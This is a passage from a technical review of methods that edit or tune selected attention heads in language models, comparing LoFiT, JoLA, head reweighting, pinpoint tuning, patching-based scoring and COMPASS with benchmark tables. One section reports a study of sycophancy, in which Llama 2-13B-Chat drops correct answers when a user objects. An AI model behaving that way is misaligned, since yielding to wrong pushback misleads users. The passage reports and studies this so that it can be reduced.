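| ITI | 33.4% | 49.5% | 34.5% | 68.2% | 46.4% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| RepE | 46.8% | 64.4% | 37.9% | 66.2% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| LoFiT | 58.1% | 75.8% | 73.4% | 89.7% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

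LoFiT beat both intervention methods on every task and every model, and its average was about 20 points above RepE's on each model. These averages count TruthfulQA twice, once for each multiple-choice score. The paper lists RepE's average on Llama 2-13B as 55.1%, but RepE's four scores average 53.7%.

LoFiT would probably have an advantage over ITI and RepE even if all three edited the same heads, because it adjusts its offsets by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the task, while ITI and RepE compute their vectors from averages and differences of activations. The gap therefore doesn't show that LoFiT found better heads.

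Yin and colleagues also trained offsets on the heads that ITI's probes selected, which separates the effect of choosing heads from the effect of learning offsets. The next table shows scores averaged across MC1, MQuAKE and CLUTRR.

| Model | ITI | Trained offsets on ITI's heads | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 48.8% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45.4% | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2-13B | 48.6% | 72.9% | 74.2% |

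Replacing ITI's offsets with trained ones raised the average by 21 to 27 points. Then replacing ITI's heads with LoFiT's added only one or two more points. Nearly all of LoFiT's lead over ITI therefore comes from training the offsets. Even on random heads, trained offsets do far better than ITI.

The choice of heads might matter more when the offsets are worse. When Zhan and colleagues used mean-difference offsets in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing only the heads shifted MC1 by about 20 points. Training may let an offset make up for a poor location because it optimizes the vector for that location.

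The training objective also gives LoFiT an advantage on TruthfulQA, because DPO trains the model to prefer true reference answers to false ones, and MC1 and MC2 measure almost the same preference on new questions. But LoFiT was also ahead when the models wrote their own answers and GPT-4 judged them. Llama 2-7B scored 33.1% on True×Info without an edit, 42.6% with ITI and 58.9% with LoFiT. For Llama 2-13B the scores were 36.3%, 36.8% and 61.2%. When asked who directed *Return of the Jedi*, the 7B model answered George Lucas without an edit and with ITI, but correctly named Richard Marquand with LoFiT.

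Exact-match scoring creates a different problem for the reasoning tasks, since a model can lose points for phrasing a correct answer in the wrong way. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, report that an unedited Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 2.45% on a test with two options per question. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must usually have failed to answer in the required form. Some of LoFiT's gains on MQuAKE and CLUTRR could likewise come from learning the expected answer format. ITI and RepE can't learn this as directly, because their vectors aren't trained to produce the expected words.

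### Why rank by scaling if the final edit is an offset?

Yin and colleagues also tested a seemingly simpler method, which trains offsets on all the heads and selects those with the largest offsets. They then retrained offsets on the selected heads. This method averaged 69.9% over the three models and three tasks, compared with 73.4% for ranking heads by scaling. Much of the difference comes from TruthfulQA with Llama 2-13B, where offset-ranked heads scored 40.1% and scaling-ranked heads 56.7%. Without that comparison, the advantage of scaling shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.8, and the offset ranking was better on two of the remaining eight comparisons.

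Yin and colleagues hypothesize that scaling works better because it can only amplify or suppress what a head already outputs. An offset can add something new, which might make it easier to overfit a few hundred examples while choosing heads. The accuracy figures don't test this hypothesis. One could test it directly by checking whether rankings by offset vary more than rankings by scaling when the training examples change, or whether offsets trained on all the heads fit the training set much better than new questions.

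Another possibility is that offsets are easier to move between layers than rescalings are. The residual stream carries a constant vector forward, so training could add a similar vector in any of several neighboring layers with much the same result. The size of one head's offset would then be a poor guide to that head's importance. A rescaled output varies with the text, so an edit to another head can't replace it as easily.

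Lai and colleagues criticize LoFiT for selecting heads where multiplication helps in the first stage, then using only addition in the second. For example, if training mostly suppresses a head's output, the head's scaling vector will be large, but no fixed offset can cancel an output that changes with every sentence. In Lai and colleagues' own tests, offsets contributed more than scaling to the final performance. This supports editing with offsets, but it doesn't show which measurement best identifies where to apply them.

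### Reading the offsets as words

The numbers in a trained offset have no obvious meaning. To interpret them, Yin and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final one and looks at which tokens it favors. For a head's offset, this amounts to

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U W_O^h v^h)$$

where $W_O^h$ is the head's part of the output projection and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. They listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for several heads in Llama 2-7B.

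After training on CLUTRR, one head in layer 19 favored "cousin", "father", "uncle" and "sister". Another in layer 22 favored "ancest", "parent" and "founder", along with the Spanish and French words for father. Some of these, such as "founder" and the fragment "ancest", never appear in the training data, so the offsets seem to point toward family relationships in general as well as the specific answer words.

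The TruthfulQA offsets favored words used to qualify or correct a claim. The top tokens included "except", "rare" and "rarely" for one head, "actual" and "Actually" for another, and "particularly" and "behaviour" for a third. But the lists also included fragments with no clear connection to truth, such as "BCETO" and "urm", and Yin and colleagues say only that some of the offsets can be read this way.

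The logit lens is most reliable near the end of the model. The CLUTRR head whose list includes "descend", "family" and "relatives" is in the last layer, where only an MLP block and a final normalization come between the offset and the token scores. The "actual" head is in layer 12, so the logit lens skips the nineteen later layers that process its offset before the model predicts a word.

Even an accurate reading would not fully explain the improvement on CLUTRR. An offset in the last layer pushes toward roughly the same family words for every story, so it can't by itself make the model produce "aunt" for one story and "grandfather" for another. It could help by steering the model away from answers that aren't family words, leaving the model's existing reasoning to determine the right family word. Offsets in earlier layers could do more, because later layers can respond to them differently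 depending on the story. On TruthfulQA, the hedging words raise the possibility that some of the gain in truthfulness comes from a more cautious style. For example, one LoFiT answer about why snakes stretch out near other animals ends by calling this "not a common behaviour".

### Tests on other models

The original experiments covered English questions with short contexts and short answers, and models with at most 13 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues note that the heads selected, and the effect of editing them, could differ for long texts or much larger models. They released code for the same three models, so testing LoFiT on newer ones has meant adapting that code or reimplementing the method.

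Two later groups got quite different results. Lai and colleagues ran LoFiT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 200 training examples per task. The commonsense score below averages eight tests, and MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult ten-option questions from 14 subjects.

| Model and test | Zero-shot | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense reasoning | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 40.0% | 27.8% |
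| Qwen, commonsense reasoning | 78.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 37.2% | 43.1% |

LoFiT made the model worse in two of the four cases. It also slightly lowered BLEU, a standard measure of text quality, on writing tasks for both models. These figures average five hyperparameter settings, with 32, 64 or 128 heads and two learning rates, while Yin and colleagues searched for good settings for each model and task. The averages therefore reflect LoFiT without careful tuning better than they reflect its best performance. Learning rates that were too low wouldn't explain the losses, since offsets that stayed near zero would leave the model near its zero-shot score. On commonsense reasoning with Qwen, every method Lai and colleagues used for comparison fell below zero-shot, so some of the loss may come from training on so few examples.

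In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) reimplemented LoFiT for three sizes of Qwen2.5, using 5,000 training examples and the top 10% of heads. The task was to choose the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. LoFiT raised accuracy from 50.8% to 72.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 66.6% to 78.3% in the 3-billion one and from 77.6% to 81.4% in the 7-billion one. The smallest model's gain is partly due to format. Before the edit, its accuracy was close to chance, and when the two explanations were swapped, it still chose the same position on 95% of items, which suggests that it mostly picked by position.

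Luo and colleagues also tried a shorter procedure on the smallest model, selecting heads with 1,250 of the examples and training the offsets in a single pass over the other 3,750. This scored 74.2%, better than the full procedure with three passes. They then tested the models trained with the full procedure on two tasks that weren't part of the training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell by 5.7 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, it rose by 0.7 points in the smallest and fell by 2.6 in the largest.

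## Training selected heads with gates, single scalars or full weights

LoFiT chooses its heads before it trains the offsets, so it can't drop a head that proves useless during training or add one that it missed. JoLA avoids this by choosing heads and training their edits in the same run. Attention Head Reweighting trains one number per head and has no separate selection step. Supervised pinpoint tuning, like LoFiT, selects heads first. It does this by swapping their outputs between two prompts, then trains the heads' own weights.

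### JoLA: an offset, a scaling vector and two gates

Lai and colleagues give every head an offset $v^h$ and a scaling vector, which they write as a change $m^h$ from one, as LoFiT does. Each of the two has its own gate, a single number between 0 and 1:

$$z_t^h \leftarrow (1+g_m^h\,m^h)\odot z_t^h+g_v^h\,v^h$$

Setting both gates to zero removes the edit and leaves the head working exactly as it did in the original model.

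If one element of a head's output is 1.0, the offset is 0.4, the offset gate is 0.5 and the scaling gate is 0, the new value is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. An output of 3.0 would become 3.2, because the offset adds 0.2 whatever the output's value. If the scaling gate is 1 instead and the scaling element is −0.3, the output is multiplied by 0.7 before the offset is added. The output of 1.0 then becomes 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the output of 3.0 becomes 2.1 + 0.2 = 2.3.

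JoLA trains two vectors and two gates per head, which is 258 numbers for a head of width 128. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two main models in the experiments, has 1,024 such heads, for a total of 264,192 trainable numbers. Lai and colleagues report that JoLA trains 0.0002% of Llama 3's parameters, which is about 16,000 numbers. That would cover only about 60 heads, so the reported figure can't include everything that JoLA trains.

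### How the gates close

Gradient descent can't train an on-off switch, because a small change to its setting has no effect until the switch flips. It can train a gate that varies smoothly, but such a gate rarely reaches exactly zero, so nearly every head would keep a small edit. JoLA instead draws each gate's value at random during training and learns how likely each value is. It uses the hard-concrete distribution, which *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) developed for removing unneeded weights from neural networks.

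For each gate, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\phi}{\tau}\right),\qquad g=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$, and a higher $\phi$ makes the gate more likely to be open. The temperature $\tau$, which is 0.33 in JoLA, controls how strongly the samples cluster near the two ends. The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever falls outside 0 and 1. This lets a gate be exactly 0 or exactly 1. (The stretch limits here come from an example by Louizos and colleagues.)

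The probability that a gate is at least partly open has a simple formula:

$$P(g\neq 0)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\phi-\tau\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)\approx\mathrm{sigmoid}(\phi+0.79)$$

At $\phi=0$, a gate is fully closed in 31% of draws, fully open in 31% and partly open in the remaining 38%. At $\phi=-3$, it is at least partly open in only about 10% of draws.

JoLA adds these probabilities up over all the gates and includes the sum in the training loss:

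$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_h\left[P(g_v^h\neq0)+P(g_m^h\neq0)\right]$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates. It is called the expected-L0 penalty after the L0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries in a list. LoFiT's L1 penalty also shrinks useful elements, but the L0 penalty for an open gate is the same regardless of the size of the vector it controls, so a useful edit can grow without increasing the penalty.

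The penalty always pushes gates toward closing, while the task loss pushes them open where an edit helps. A gate at $\phi=-3$ can still reopen, because its edit takes effect in one draw out of ten and any benefit can then lower the task loss. After training, JoLA drops edits whose gates have an expected value near zero and fixes every other gate at its expected value. A gate at $\phi=0$ would stay at 0.5, as in the worked example.

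Lai and colleagues tracked the gates during training on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Both kinds of gates started open and became steadily more likely to close. They interpret this as the removal of redundant heads, but the penalty pushes every gate toward zero, so many gates would close even if the choice among heads were nearly arbitrary.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) puts one trainable gate on each head's whole output, so that closing a gate removes the head. The paper uses the gates to study models, not to improve them, and fits them twice, once with a penalty that favors open gates and once with one that favors closed gates. A head whose gate stays open both times supports the task, and a head whose gate closes both times interferes with it. If the gate follows the penalty, opening in the first fit and closing in the second, the head is irrelevant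 to the task.

Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models. On syntax and commonsense questions, between 57% and 75% of heads supported the task in at least one run, but in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, fewer than 5% did so in every run. Math was more stable, with 18% to 38% of heads supporting it in every run. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the task. JoLA's gates select heads worth editing rather than heads that support a task, but another seed might likewise leave a different set of gates open. Lai and colleagues used one fixed sample of 200 training examples per task, so their experiments don't test how much the choice of heads depends on the sample.

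### JoLA's ablations

With those 200 examples, JoLA scored higher than LoRA on average on both main models. Lai and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or replacing them one at a time, mostly on six tasks: two commonsense tests, law and physics questions, and two tasks that turn structured data into sentences.

Removing the gates, so that every head kept its edits, made the results clearly worse. Lai and colleagues suggest that editing some heads disrupts the model, while editing others does not. Overfitting could also explain the result, because without gates all 262,144 vector elements are fitted to only 200 examples. In that case, closing a random subset of the gates might help too. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence for making fewer edits than for JoLA's particular choice of heads.

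Sharing one gate between a head's scaling and offset vectors gave better results than the unedited model but worse results than using a separate gate for each. With a shared gate, a head can't get an offset without also getting a scaling vector, even when only the offset is useful, although training could still shrink the unwanted vector toward zero.

Lai and colleagues argue that offsets work better than scaling because an offset adjusts the head's output directly, while scaling changes it "uniformly" and may distort it. "Uniformly" isn't quite right, because a scaling vector has a separate factor for each element. A simpler explanation is that an offset can add something the head's output lacks. Lai and colleagues also say that JoLA prioritizes offsets, but its formula and penalty treat the two gates identically, so any priority has to emerge in training.

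The last ablation replaced JoLA's gates with each of three methods from research on pruning, which removes heads to make a model smaller. SMP trains a separate network to identify unimportant heads, DSP repeatedly picks the top $K$ heads using a smooth approximation to ranking, and PASS optimizes toward a fixed level of sparsity. JoLA's gates did better than all three, especially with little data. Lai and colleagues attribute this to SMP's need for large datasets, DSP's sensitivity to noisy gradients and PASS's tendency to overfit, though the comparison doesn't test these explanations. Pruning methods also look for heads that a model can do without, which may not be the heads least worth editing.

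### When a fixed gate does harm

JoLA's gates change only during training, although Lai and colleagues call the gating dynamic. After training, JoLA applies the same offset and scaling factors at every token of every text. Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, tested whether this matters in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They edited the heads that gather information from the audio. Their method multiplies each JoLA gate by a second gate, which the model recomputes at every token from three features of the head's attention: its largest weight, how spread out the weights are, and how far the focus has moved since the previous token. This adds four trainable numbers per head.

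They trained both versions on recordings without speech, whose correct transcript is empty. The largest unedited model produced text for 89% of such clips in the test set.

| Whisper-Large-v3 | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.2% | 1.9% |
| JoLA, 15 passes | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| AURA, 15 passes | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| JoLA, 25 passes | 1.0% | 15.2% |
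| AURA, 25 passes | 0.9% | 4.4% |

AURA and JoLA suppressed false text about equally well, but JoLA damaged ordinary transcription much more. A weaker edit by AURA wouldn't fully explain this, because AURA made fewer errors on speech even when the two produced false text at the same rate. The setup put JoLA at a disadvantage, though, because the training data contained no speech, so nothing discouraged JoLA from suppressing words everywhere. When Shankar and colleagues trained on speech, AURA had the lower error rate in 13 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other two, but eight of the 13 differences were under half a percentage point.

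### Attention Head Reweighting: one number per head

Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, reduce the edit to a single number $\beta_h$ for each head:

$$\tilde{x}_t=x_t+\sum_{h=1}^{H}(1+\beta_h)\,W_O^h z_t^h$$

Every $\beta_h$ starts at 0, which leaves the model unchanged. A value of 1 doubles the head's contribution, −1 removes it, and anything below −1 reverses its sign. The gates in causal head gating can only weaken a head, because they never exceed 1. After training, each head's block of the output projection can be multiplied by $1+\beta_h$, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

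Llama-3.2-1B has 512 of these numbers and Qwen3-8B has 1,152. They are all trained together, with a penalty on their overall size. An L1 penalty keeps many of them at zero, so training also selects which heads to change, and a stronger penalty selects fewer. With an L2 penalty, the default, nearly every head changes a little. Oikarinen and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two in a test on movie reviews.

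A single scalar can't change the direction of a head's output. In the earlier LoFiT example, a scaling vector turned an output of (0.6, 0.2) into (0.78, 0.12). With one scalar, the first element must stay three times as large as the second, so raising it to 0.78 also raises the second to 0.26. Like a scaling vector, a single scalar can't add new information or change the head's attention pattern.

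This limit also affects which heads the method picks up. When training starts, the gradient for $\beta_h$ is the sum of the gradients that the elements of LoFiT's scaling vector would receive:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\beta_h}=\sum_t z_t^h\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t^h}$$

If strengthening one element of a head's output and weakening another would reduce the loss, the two effects can cancel and leave $\beta_h$ near zero. LoFiT could still rank that head highly.

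The method therefore works best when some head already does something useful. Oikarinen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to tell phishing links from legitimate ones and found a head in layer 14 whose scalar increased on this task but not on three others. At the last token, this head attends only to the word "Phishing" in the prompt, whether or not the link is legitimate. Raising its scalar strengthens whatever it copies from that word.

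Oikarinen and colleagues train on prompts that contain ten labeled examples in a row, and the model learns to predict each label from the ones before it. This raised accuracy by about ten points on average compared with training on one example at a time, for their method as well as for LoRA and the other baselines. Some of the amplified heads may therefore help the model use the examples in its prompt, rather than perform the particular task. All six datasets are text classification, and they expect the method to work less well on tasks that need fine control over wording. The method beat LoRA on average with 50 or fewer training examples, but other methods overtook it by about 300.

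### Supervised pinpoint tuning: the heads' own weights

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce sycophancy, which here means giving in when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer. When Llama 2-13B-Chat had answered correctly and the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it wrongly admitted to a mistake in 99.9% of cases and switched to a wrong answer in 81%.

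To find the heads involved, they used path patching, which measures a head's effect by replacing its output:

1. Run the model on a conversation that ends with the objection and record every head's output.
2. Run it on the same conversation with "I do think that's right" in place of "I don't think that's right", and record the outputs again.
3. Repeat the first run, but give one head its output from the second. Hold all the other heads at their values from the first run, and let the MLP blocks respond.
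4. Measure how the model's preference for starting its reply with "Apologies" instead of "Yes" has changed.

The preference is the score for "Apologies" divided by the sum of the two scores. If it falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the head's effect is −5%. Chen and colleagues average this over many conversations and rank the heads by the result. In Llama 2-13B-Chat, the largest effect was a 5.1% drop, from a head in layer 31, and only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. Because the other heads stay fixed, the method measures only a head's direct effect on the reply. A head that works by passing information to later heads would get a low score.

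As a check, Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top heads with their average over the "I do think that's right" conversations. As they replaced more heads, the rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the objection rose from 30% to 44%, close to the model's 49% before any objection. These heads clearly influence the behavior, but the replacement outputs come from conversations in which the user agreed, so replacing a head that only detects the objection would have similar effects. The top heads' attention patterns fit this interpretation, with an average weight of 0.46 on the objection, compared with 0.15 for other heads.

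Chen and colleagues then trained the weights of the top 32 heads in the 7-billion-parameter models, 64 in the 13- and 14-billion-parameter models and 192 in the largest, and froze everything else. In Llama 2-7B, they trained each selected head's share of the query, key, value and output matrices, a total of 67.1 million parameters for 32 heads. Mistral-7B and Llama 2-70B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value matrices, so they trained only the query and output matrices in these models to avoid changing unselected heads. This halved the number of trained parameters in Mistral-7B to 33.6 million.

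Training only these two matrices can still change which tokens the head attends to and how its output affects the residual stream, but not what the keys encode about each token or what the values extract from it. Those changes were enough for Mistral-7B to stand by 70% of its correct answers without admitting a mistake, up from 5% before training and more than with full fine-tuning.

The training conversations include both correct and incorrect first answers, each followed by an objection. The model learns to defend the correct answers and apologize for the incorrect ones. Training on correct answers alone could teach it never to back down. Llama 2-13B is trained for 240 steps of 32 conversations each, or 7,680 in total, compared with JoLA's 200 examples per task.

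When Chen and colleagues repeated the path patching after training, the five heads that originally had the largest effects had lost much of their influence. The effect of one head in layer 16 fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. Training therefore weakened the direct route that path patching had found, though it might also have changed indirect routes that the method doesn't measure.

### Comparing the three methods

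The parameter counts below are for a head of the size found in Llama 2-7B.

| Method | What it trains | Numbers per head | When it chooses heads | How the edit depends on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoLA | Offset, scaling vector and two gates | 258 | During training | The offset is constant; the scaling effect varies with the head's output |
| Attention Head Reweighting | One scalar | 1 | No separate choice; an L1 penalty leaves many heads unchanged | The effect is proportional to the head's output |
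| Supervised pinpoint tuning | Query, key, value and output weights | 2,097,152 | Before training, by path patching | Both the attention pattern and the copied information can change |

The methods also differ in what they show about the heads they select. JoLA keeps a head if editing it helps, but the offset may add something the head never produced, so the head may have played no part in the task before. A large scalar in Attention Head Reweighting is better evidence about the original head, because the scalar can only strengthen or weaken what the head already does. Path patching gives the most direct evidence of the three, because it measures a head's effect in the unedited model. Pinpoint tuning then changes the selected heads' weights, so its success shows that these heads can learn the new behavior, though other heads might be able to learn it too.

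## Choosing heads by their effect on the output

A probe can rank a head highly because of information that no later layer uses. A causal score instead measures how the model's answer changes when the head's output is changed. Chen and colleagues used path patching to compute such scores in their work on sycophancy. Several methods compute or estimate causal scores, and each misses some of the ways a head can affect the output.

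### Knockout and activation patching

Knockout sets a head's output to zero and runs the model again. If $M(x)$ measures the behavior on a prompt $x$, the head's effect is

$$K_h=M(x\mid z^h\leftarrow 0)-M(x)$$

$M$ is often the difference between two logits, the scores the model gives to tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3.0 above the wrong answer's, and removing a head reduces the difference to 1.8. The effect is −1.2, so the head supports the right answer. Testing every head this way takes one run per head, or 1,024 runs per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B.

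A head may never output zero in normal use, so knockout can disturb later layers in ways that have little to do with the head's role. Activation patching instead inserts the output that the same head produces on a second prompt, $x'$:

$$P_h=M(x\mid z^h\leftarrow z^h(x'))-M(x)$$

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used an early form of this analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2 models, and found that the heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers. Patching takes about as much compute as knockout, but it also needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the property under study, because the score reflects every difference between them.

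Unlike path patching, which holds the other heads fixed, knockout and ordinary patching let all later layers respond, so the measured effect includes the head's indirect effects and any compensation by later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when one head is disrupted, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced this repair in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. If the heads that normally copy the name stop working, backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves. Other heads, which normally lower the name's probability, attend to it less and so suppress it less. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair. A head can therefore have a small knockout effect even if it contributes a lot to the intact model's output.

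A head can also have a large effect only when the model answers in a particular way. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), patching in Gemma-4-26B showed that a few heads had nearly all the effect on an abstract matching task. Zeroing the three strongest reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance. But with the same heads zeroed, the model scored 100% when it could write out its reasoning first.

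Causal head gating fits its gates to all the heads together, so the gates offer a partial check on patching. Nam and colleagues repeated two earlier patching studies and found that the heads selected by patching tended to have gates that stayed open.

### Estimates from gradients

A gradient can estimate the patching effect for every head at once:

$$P_h\approx\left(z^h(x')-z^h(x)\right)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial z^h}$$

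This method, called attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many heads the model has. Replacing $z^h(x')$ with zeros estimates the knockout effect as the negative of gradient times activation. Attention Head Reweighting uses the same product, with the training loss as $M$, for its first update to each head's scalar.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate, and in a transformer it often doesn't. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe in *AtP* how this can hide an important head. Suppose a head raises $M$ by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 4%, the estimate falls to about 0.01. They recommend using the gradient to shortlist components and then actually patching those components.

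In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinear responses in the rest of the network. The main term missing from the gradient estimate is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. If the gradient estimate is 1.0 and this term is −0.8, the corrected estimate is 0.2. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, here 0.8. A score near one means the original estimate may be badly wrong. The correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

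### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution needs only one forward pass and no gradient. Every head adds $W_O^h z^h$ to the residual stream, and the model computes the logit of token $y$ by taking the dot product of the final stream with a fixed vector $r_y$. With normalization left out, the head's direct contribution to that logit is

$$D_h=r_y\cdot W_O^h z^h$$

The formula leaves out what later layers do with the head's output, so, like the logit lens, it is most reliable near the end of the model. An early head that affects the output only through later heads could score zero.

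A test on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that this omission sometimes does little harm. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted models to follow the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, when a user's message contradicts it. For each prompt, they split every head's direct contribution to the first answer token by the part of the prompt it came from. They then selected the heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the developer's. They edited the values those heads read rather than the heads' outputs, multiplying values from the developer's instruction by 3.5 and values from the user's by 0.25.

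The share of responses that followed the developer's instruction rose from 8% to 82%, averaged over four versions of the test. Choosing heads by gradient times activation, which includes effects through later layers, also gave 82%. Editing only the heads that direct attribution had rejected gave 10%. But editing every head gave 83%, so selecting heads did not make the model follow the instruction more often, though it did reduce the share of outputs that degenerated into repetition from 0.29% to 0.02%.

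### COMPASS: scoring the edit itself

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) apply direct logit attribution to the offset they plan to add rather than to the head's existing output. They wanted to improve math answers from models told to answer directly. Such a prompt discourages chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

COMPASS first runs the model once on a set of training problems, marks each answer right or wrong, and records every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, the correctness direction $\theta^h$ is the head's mean output on problems the model got right minus its mean output on problems it got wrong, scaled to length one. The offset is $\alpha\sigma^h\theta^h$, as in ITI.

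For GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), Dutta and colleagues used 800 right and 800 wrong answers. The two groups contain different problems, so the direction may partly separate easy problems from hard ones. It may also separate cases where the model was about to explain itself from cases where it was about to give only an answer.

The target comes from the first token of each answer. Let $p_+$ contain the share of right answers that start with each token, and $p_-$ the same for wrong answers. If "To" opened 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its entry in $p_+-p_-$ would be 0.4. In the example Dutta and colleagues show, right answers most often began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, which opens a formula. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ translates these differences into a direction in the residual stream, and the score measures how far the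 head's offset points that way:

$$u=W_U^{\top}(p_+-p_-),\qquad s^h=u\cdot\left(W_O^h\,\sigma^h\theta^h\right)$$

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the target $u$ is (2, 0, −1). A head whose offset contributes (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 0. A head that contributes (0.3, 0.1, −0.2) scores 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. The first contribution is about two and a half times as long, but nearly all of it lies in the second dimension, where $u$ is 0.

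Dutta and colleagues call the selected heads causal, although they compute the score without changing the model. A high score means that an offset at this head should favor the tokens that usually begin correct answers. It is weaker evidence of what the head normally does, though $\sigma^h$ and $\theta^h$ come from the head's own variation across problems.

Because the score leaves out later layers, Dutta and colleagues don't trust it to compare heads at different depths. They add up the positive scores in each layer, and the sums are close to zero for the first two thirds of the model and rise sharply near the end. Each candidate set of layers runs from a late layer to the last one. They use a separate set of 300 problems to choose among these sets and to set $\alpha$, and COMPASS then edits the eight best heads in the chosen layers. In the comparison of layers they show, this procedure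 picked only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the last two of Qwen3-4B.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, SVAMP (one-step arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (500 test problems from MATH). Fractional Reasoning is a rival method that shifts every layer along the difference between chain-of-thought and direct prompts.

| Model and test | Direct prompt | ITI | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
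| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 79.9% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 65.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 85.6% | 79.3% |
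| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |

COMPASS beat the direct prompt in every test. Its gains on GSM8K average 23 points, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 16. On Llama, it matched the chain-of-thought prompt on GSM8K (83.7% against 83.4%). Dutta and colleagues report that it generated 20 to 70% fewer tokens than chain of thought across the tests.

Editing the heads that ITI selected with probes made the models worse in eight of the nine cases. On MATH-500, Llama's score fell from 40.8% to 23.6% (the baseline is 40.8% in the paper's text but 42.4% in its results table). Both methods edited eight heads along mean-difference directions, so they differ mainly in which heads they chose. However, Dutta and colleagues tried ITI only at strengths from 8 to 32. An offset near zero would have left the model at its baseline, so the losses show that strong edits to these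 heads are harmful, but a weaker edit might still have helped.

### How much of the gain is the word "To"?

In one GSM8K example, Llama is asked how much milk a farmer collects and wrongly answers "15 kg". With COMPASS, its answer begins "To find the total milk collected" and reaches the right number after a short calculation. The edit may do little more than get the model to start explaining, despite instructions not to.

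When COMPASS edits only the last layer of Llama, no later attention head uses that layer's output, so the offset can influence the rest of the answer only by changing which tokens the model writes. The arithmetic has to come almost entirely from the model's existing abilities, applied to the text it has written so far. Answer lengths also fit this account, since Gemma's answers on SVAMP averaged three tokens when it answered directly and 51 under COMPASS.

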